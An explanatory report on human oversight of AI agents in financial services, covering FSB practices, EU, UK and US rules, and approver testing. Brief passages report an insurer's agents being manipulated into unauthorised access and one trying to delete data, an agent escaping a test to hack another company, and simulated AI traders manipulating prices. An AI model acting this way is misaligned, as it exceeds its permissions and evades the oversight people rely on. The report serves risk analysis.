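Approvers also need to find out when they were wrong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study wanted more feedback on results and clearer guidance on when to override the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training people with cases known to be wrong and making sure that overriding the AI doesn't hurt their careers. Planted proposals can serve as this training if the company shows approvers within a day or so what they missed and doesn't use the results to punish them.

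## What regulators require and what banks do

A bank can plant errors to measure how many its approvers catch, but the main laws on automated decisions don't require it to. Those laws mostly protect individuals, such as someone refused a loan. For a £300,000 supplier payment or an £18m provision, the guidance on AI is largely voluntary, and the binding rules are mostly older ones that apply whether or not the bank uses AI.

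### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft published in June, offers financial firms a "menu" of 12 non-binding practices, from board oversight to supplier management. Small firms and low-risk uses may need only some of them. Firms that follow the practices must still comply with local law.

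The draft separates how material a use of AI is from how risky it is. A use is material if it matters to the firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet its legal duties, including those to customers. Its risk depends on the harm it could do. For example, an agent that sorts incoming post is immaterial. But if it can open every customer's file, one malicious letter could lead it to expose thousands of them. A firm that looked only at materiality would give this agent too little oversight.

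Both ratings apply to a use of AI as a whole. A payments agent would get one rating for materiality and one for risk, even though it might handle a £600 repair invoice and a £300,000 payment on the same morning. So the firm still needs a rule for routing individual recommendations.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) also wants firms to rate risk before and after controls. When the control is human approval, the second rating depends on the share of errors that approvers catch. Suppose an agent proposes £100m of payments a year, 0.5% of that money would go out wrongly, and money paid out wrongly can't be recovered. The expected loss before controls is £500,000. If the firm assumes that approvers catch 60% of the errors by value, it expects to lose £200,000 after controls. If a test with planted errors then shows that they catch only 20%, the expected loss after controls is £400,000.

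The draft's list of risk factors includes an agent's autonomy, its access to systems and sensitive data, and whether people can feasibly oversee it. Surprisingly, the list omits how easily the firm can undo the agent's actions, which can determine whether a review is worthwhile.

According to the draft, oversight is meaningful if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Otherwise it is nominal box-ticking. The test covers most of what a good approver needs. Time is arguably part of ability, but a firm could easily overlook it and conclude that a trained clerk with 72 seconds per payment passes the test.

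To strengthen the incentive, the FSB suggests rewarding people for the quality of their oversight decisions. It also suggests that firms track when people override the AI, have live systems monitored by staff who didn't build them, and investigate people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. Consistent approval is a reasonable ground for investigation, but the firm would still need to plant errors in the recommendations to tell careless approvers from careful ones.

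The draft defines "human in the loop" as human approval of every decision, which is stricter than Kandikatla and Radeljić's definition. It suggests this approach where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. With a "human on the loop", a person steps in periodically or when necessary, for instance when the AI's reported confidence is low. Other forms of oversight include a customer's right to appeal and a "kill switch", which can shut a system down or return its work to people in stages.

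For agents that carry out transactions, especially with customers' money, the draft suggests human approval or dual authorisation (approval by two people) above a certain value, which it does not specify. It also suggests keeping an audit trail and keeping agents away from payment systems, so that a person has to execute each payment.

A value threshold of this kind would stop a single £300,000 payment but not 10,000 refunds of £500. A firm that adopted only this suggestion would still need a cumulative cap and two approvers who work from different information.

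### What the final text changed

The FSB published its final text on 15 October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the FSB now wants more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

A risk-based trigger, such as a change of bank details, can catch payments that a value threshold misses. Suppose a company requires approval above £15,000 and its agent proposes to pay £14,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. Under the value threshold alone, the payment would go through without approval. If 40% of such payments are wrong, as in the earlier example, and the money can't be recovered, the expected loss is £5,600.

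Being "clear" matters as much as being "risk-based", because a vague trigger such as "the payment seems unusual" leaves the agent or its developers to decide what is unusual. A separate program can check a clear trigger, such as "the bank details changed in the past 30 days", against the company's own records.

The FSB also dropped the June draft's idea that firms should adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text instead warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

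That was a sensible change, although part of the comparison with employees still holds. An agent should have its own identity and an approval limit, and it shouldn't approve its own proposals. But a clerk told to clear the backlog of unpaid invoices by Friday knows not to delete them, and an agent might not. A manager can also learn a lot about a clerk from a few months' good work, but an agent's past work may be a poor guide if its supplier replaces the model, which can happen overnight. A company that manages an agent like a promising junior employee may raise the agent's limits too soon.

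According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the practices are still voluntary, and the revisions also cover documentation, transparency and suppliers. The report includes a case study of a large life insurer whose tests showed that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

The FSB attributed its stronger recommendations to feedback on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct risks and controls. Policymakers also had recent incidents in mind, including one in July in which, according to Reuters, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An agent that can break into other systems might also bypass an approval step, so the trigger and the payment controls need to run on software that the agent can't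 change.

### Guidance in the UK and Singapore

The UK FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The regulator drew them from its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, which includes a programme for testing live AI systems. Prickett (2026) reports in *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI* that the FCA urged firms to focus on resilience and consumer outcomes. The examples can help a firm compare its controls with those of its peers, but they don't include an approval limit it could copy.

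In November the FCA added a page on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The wider audience makes sense because consumers may soon use agents that their bank neither built nor controls. A bank can add an approval step to its own payments agent, but not to a shopping agent that a customer runs on another company's software. In that case, the bank can only decide what to do when the agent's instruction arrives.

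In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Including reliance is useful because a model's official role may understate its influence. But if a firm averaged the three ratings, a low complexity rating could offset a high impact rating.

### EU law on credit decisions

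The EU's AI Act is binding, but its human-oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, these include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, and AI that assesses risk and sets prices for their life or health insurance. The credit category excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include lending to companies, supplier payments, trades or provisions, however large.

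Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

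Under the EU AI Act, a lender that uses AI to assess loan applications must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require them to approve every loan, so a lender could let its system decide most applications while trained staff monitor it and step in. For some biometric identification systems, the Act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for credit.

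The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

European lenders already have to follow Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if national or EU law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

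In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who signs whatever the system recommends. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that people would otherwise have no effective protection, because the lender may not know how the agency calculated the score.

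In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at who had real authority. A lender that wants to show its officers decide for themselves could record what information they used and when they departed from the score. A high rate of disagreement with the score would help its legal case, though the Chinese loan officers' results show that disagreement doesn't necessarily lead to better loans.

In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. A finance department would not send a €10 decision to a senior approver, but being refused a phone contract can matter a great deal to the customer.

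### Lighter rules in the UK and the US

The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The general restriction on significant automated decisions now mainly applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health. Otherwise, a lender can automate a loan refusal if it tells the applicant about the decision and lets them comment, get a person to intervene and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a reflexive click on "approve" shouldn't be enough to avoid these safeguards.

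The change moves human review from before the decision to after it, so the review can come too late for the purchase. The safeguard also depends on applicants realising that the system may have made a mistake.

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A statement that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not specific enough. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually used, so a fluent explanation that an AI writes afterwards could break the rule if it cites different factors.

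Regulation B doesn't require anyone to review a refusal, but accurate reasons help people find errors. In Han's example, one agent left out part of an applicant's income before another agent refused the loan. If the notice gives "insufficient income" as the reason, the applicant can check this against their payslips. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people, of whom five would complain if given no reason and 30 would complain if given one. Giving reasons would uncover 25 more mistakes without employees having to read through the correct refusals.

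### Value, reversibility and effects on a person

The table includes one older rule on trading, because it binds brokers that use AI as well as those that don't.

| Rule | Status | What triggers it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB draft, agents' transactions | Voluntary | Value, above a level the firm chooses | Approval by one or two people |
| FSB final text, triggers for agents | Voluntary | Risk, as the firm assesses it | Human approval |
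| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from the start date | AI that assesses a person's credit | People who can understand, override and stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Significant effect on a person | A restriction on full automation, usually with human review on request |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Binding | Significant effect on a person | Notice, and human review on request |
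| US Regulation B | Binding | Refusal of credit | Specific reasons |
| SEC market access rule | Binding | Orders sent to an exchange | Automatic limits on value, price and size |

The binding rules on automated decisions mostly depend on how a decision affects a person, while the rules on monetary value mostly come from trading regulation. For example, EU law requires firms that trade by algorithm, whether or not it uses AI, to limit the value of each order and to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

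No rule in the table applies solely because a decision is irreversible. Irreversibility matters indirectly under the GDPR, because European data protection authorities count a prolonged or permanent impact as a sign that a decision is significant. The OCC's framework for US banks lists reversibility explicitly, but only as one factor a bank may consider.

Of the five recommendations routed earlier, only the £20,000 loan refusal clearly falls under the rules on automated decisions, assuming the applicant is an individual. The £300,000 payment depends mostly on the company's own controls. UK company law requires a board to approve the accounts that contain the £18m provision, but it doesn't require the board to ask who chose the 2% default rate.

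### How much autonomy firms give their agents

The most recent UK figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey on the subject with the FCA. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) reports that firms still make limited use of AI to trade autonomously. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put adoption at 75%, up from 58% in 2022.

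凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting, reports that 80% of the surveyed firms had deployed agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year.

Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and they described their own practices. Two per cent is therefore about two firms, and even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%. The firms may also define high autonomy differently. A firm that uses an approver in Feng and colleagues' sense, where the agent consults a human only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action, might report that a human is in control.

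The 2024 survey also produced a figure of 2%, but that was a share of AI uses, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms. The two figures therefore don't show that the level of autonomy has not changed. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that in 2024 one in 50 uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions and a further 55% involved some automated decision-making.

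Neither number measures the share of decisions that a person approves. Suppose a bank has 50 uses of AI and only one is fully autonomous, a system that screens two million card payments a day. If the other 49 produce a total of 10,000 recommendations a day, people see at most 0.5% of the AI's decisions, even though 98% of the bank's uses have some human involvement.

According to 凤凰网, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades by itself. Software at many firms has long sent orders to exchanges without a person approving each one, as Knight Capital's did, so the restriction mainly applies to deciding what to buy or sell.

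The same article describes a Wharton study that simulated AI programs trading with one another. The programs could end up manipulating prices without communicating, by repeatedly reacting to each other's moves. A person who approves one firm's trades would struggle to notice this, because each trade could look reasonable. Market-wide monitoring is more likely to reveal it.

Banks sometimes decide against using AI. In one of the FSB's case studies, a bank tested a machine-learning model, found serious problems, postponed its deployment and kept the existing model, which used no AI. Adding a human approver would have let the bank launch the new model sooner, but the approver would have had to catch faults the bank already knew about.

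### The dispute over prescriptive rules

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) said in its June draft that it didn't intend to prescribe how firms adopt AI, and that it favoured proportionate, risk-based and technology-neutral approaches. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, chairs the FSB committee responsible for the work. GFMA, which represents large financial firms around the world, welcomed the FSB's leadership on the subject in its comment letter (GFMA, 2026).

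In a November 2024 speech, Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor, argued for restraint in regulating AI. She said regulators should focus on the risks of particular uses and not fixate on the technology, and should check whether existing rules already cover a use before writing new ones. Under that approach, a tool that summarises meetings would get much less attention than one that refuses loans.

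Requiring human approval for too many payments can cost far more than it saves. Suppose a regulator required a person to approve every agent payment above £1,000. If 85% of a mistaken £2,000 payment can be recovered, the loss is about £300. If 0.5% of payments are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, each review prevents an average loss of 90p. At £50 a review, a bank making 100,000 such payments a year would spend £5m to prevent £90,000 of losses. Its approvers would also have less time to review payments where mistakes would be more serious.

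But discretion has produced some poor limits. Merrill Lynch's order limits under the SEC's market access rule, for example, were far too high to be useful. Principles also give managers little certainty. Some of the pressure on the FCA to explain what it expects of senior managers has come from industry advisers, though they would presumably object to rigid rules too.

The case for discretion is strongest when the firm would bear the loss itself. A company that sets its payment limit too high loses its own money, so it has good reason to lower the limit. The case is weaker when customers or investors would bear the loss, because the firm saves money by skipping the review and other people pay for the mistake. This is a good argument for binding rules on loan refusals, and for stricter rules than most companies now face on what their chatbots tell customers.

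Regulators could also let each bank set its own approval limits but require it to test its approvers by planting errors, measuring how many they catch and showing the results to supervisors. The FSB already recommends that firms assess whether their overseers are effective. Requiring the test would make it harder for banks to pass off a nominal approver as a meaningful one. But banks might plant errors that are easy to find, so supervisors would need to choose some of them.

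Some risks are beyond the control of any one bank. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, responded to the FSB's draft in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It praised the draft for recognising that failing to adopt AI can also be risky, for example in detecting fraud, and called the list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". The UK survey points to risks beyond that level. Other companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. If one supplier's faulty update made agents at 30 banks misread invoices on the same day, each bank's approvers would see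 only their own share of the errors. Supervisors could spot the pattern sooner if banks had to report near misses.
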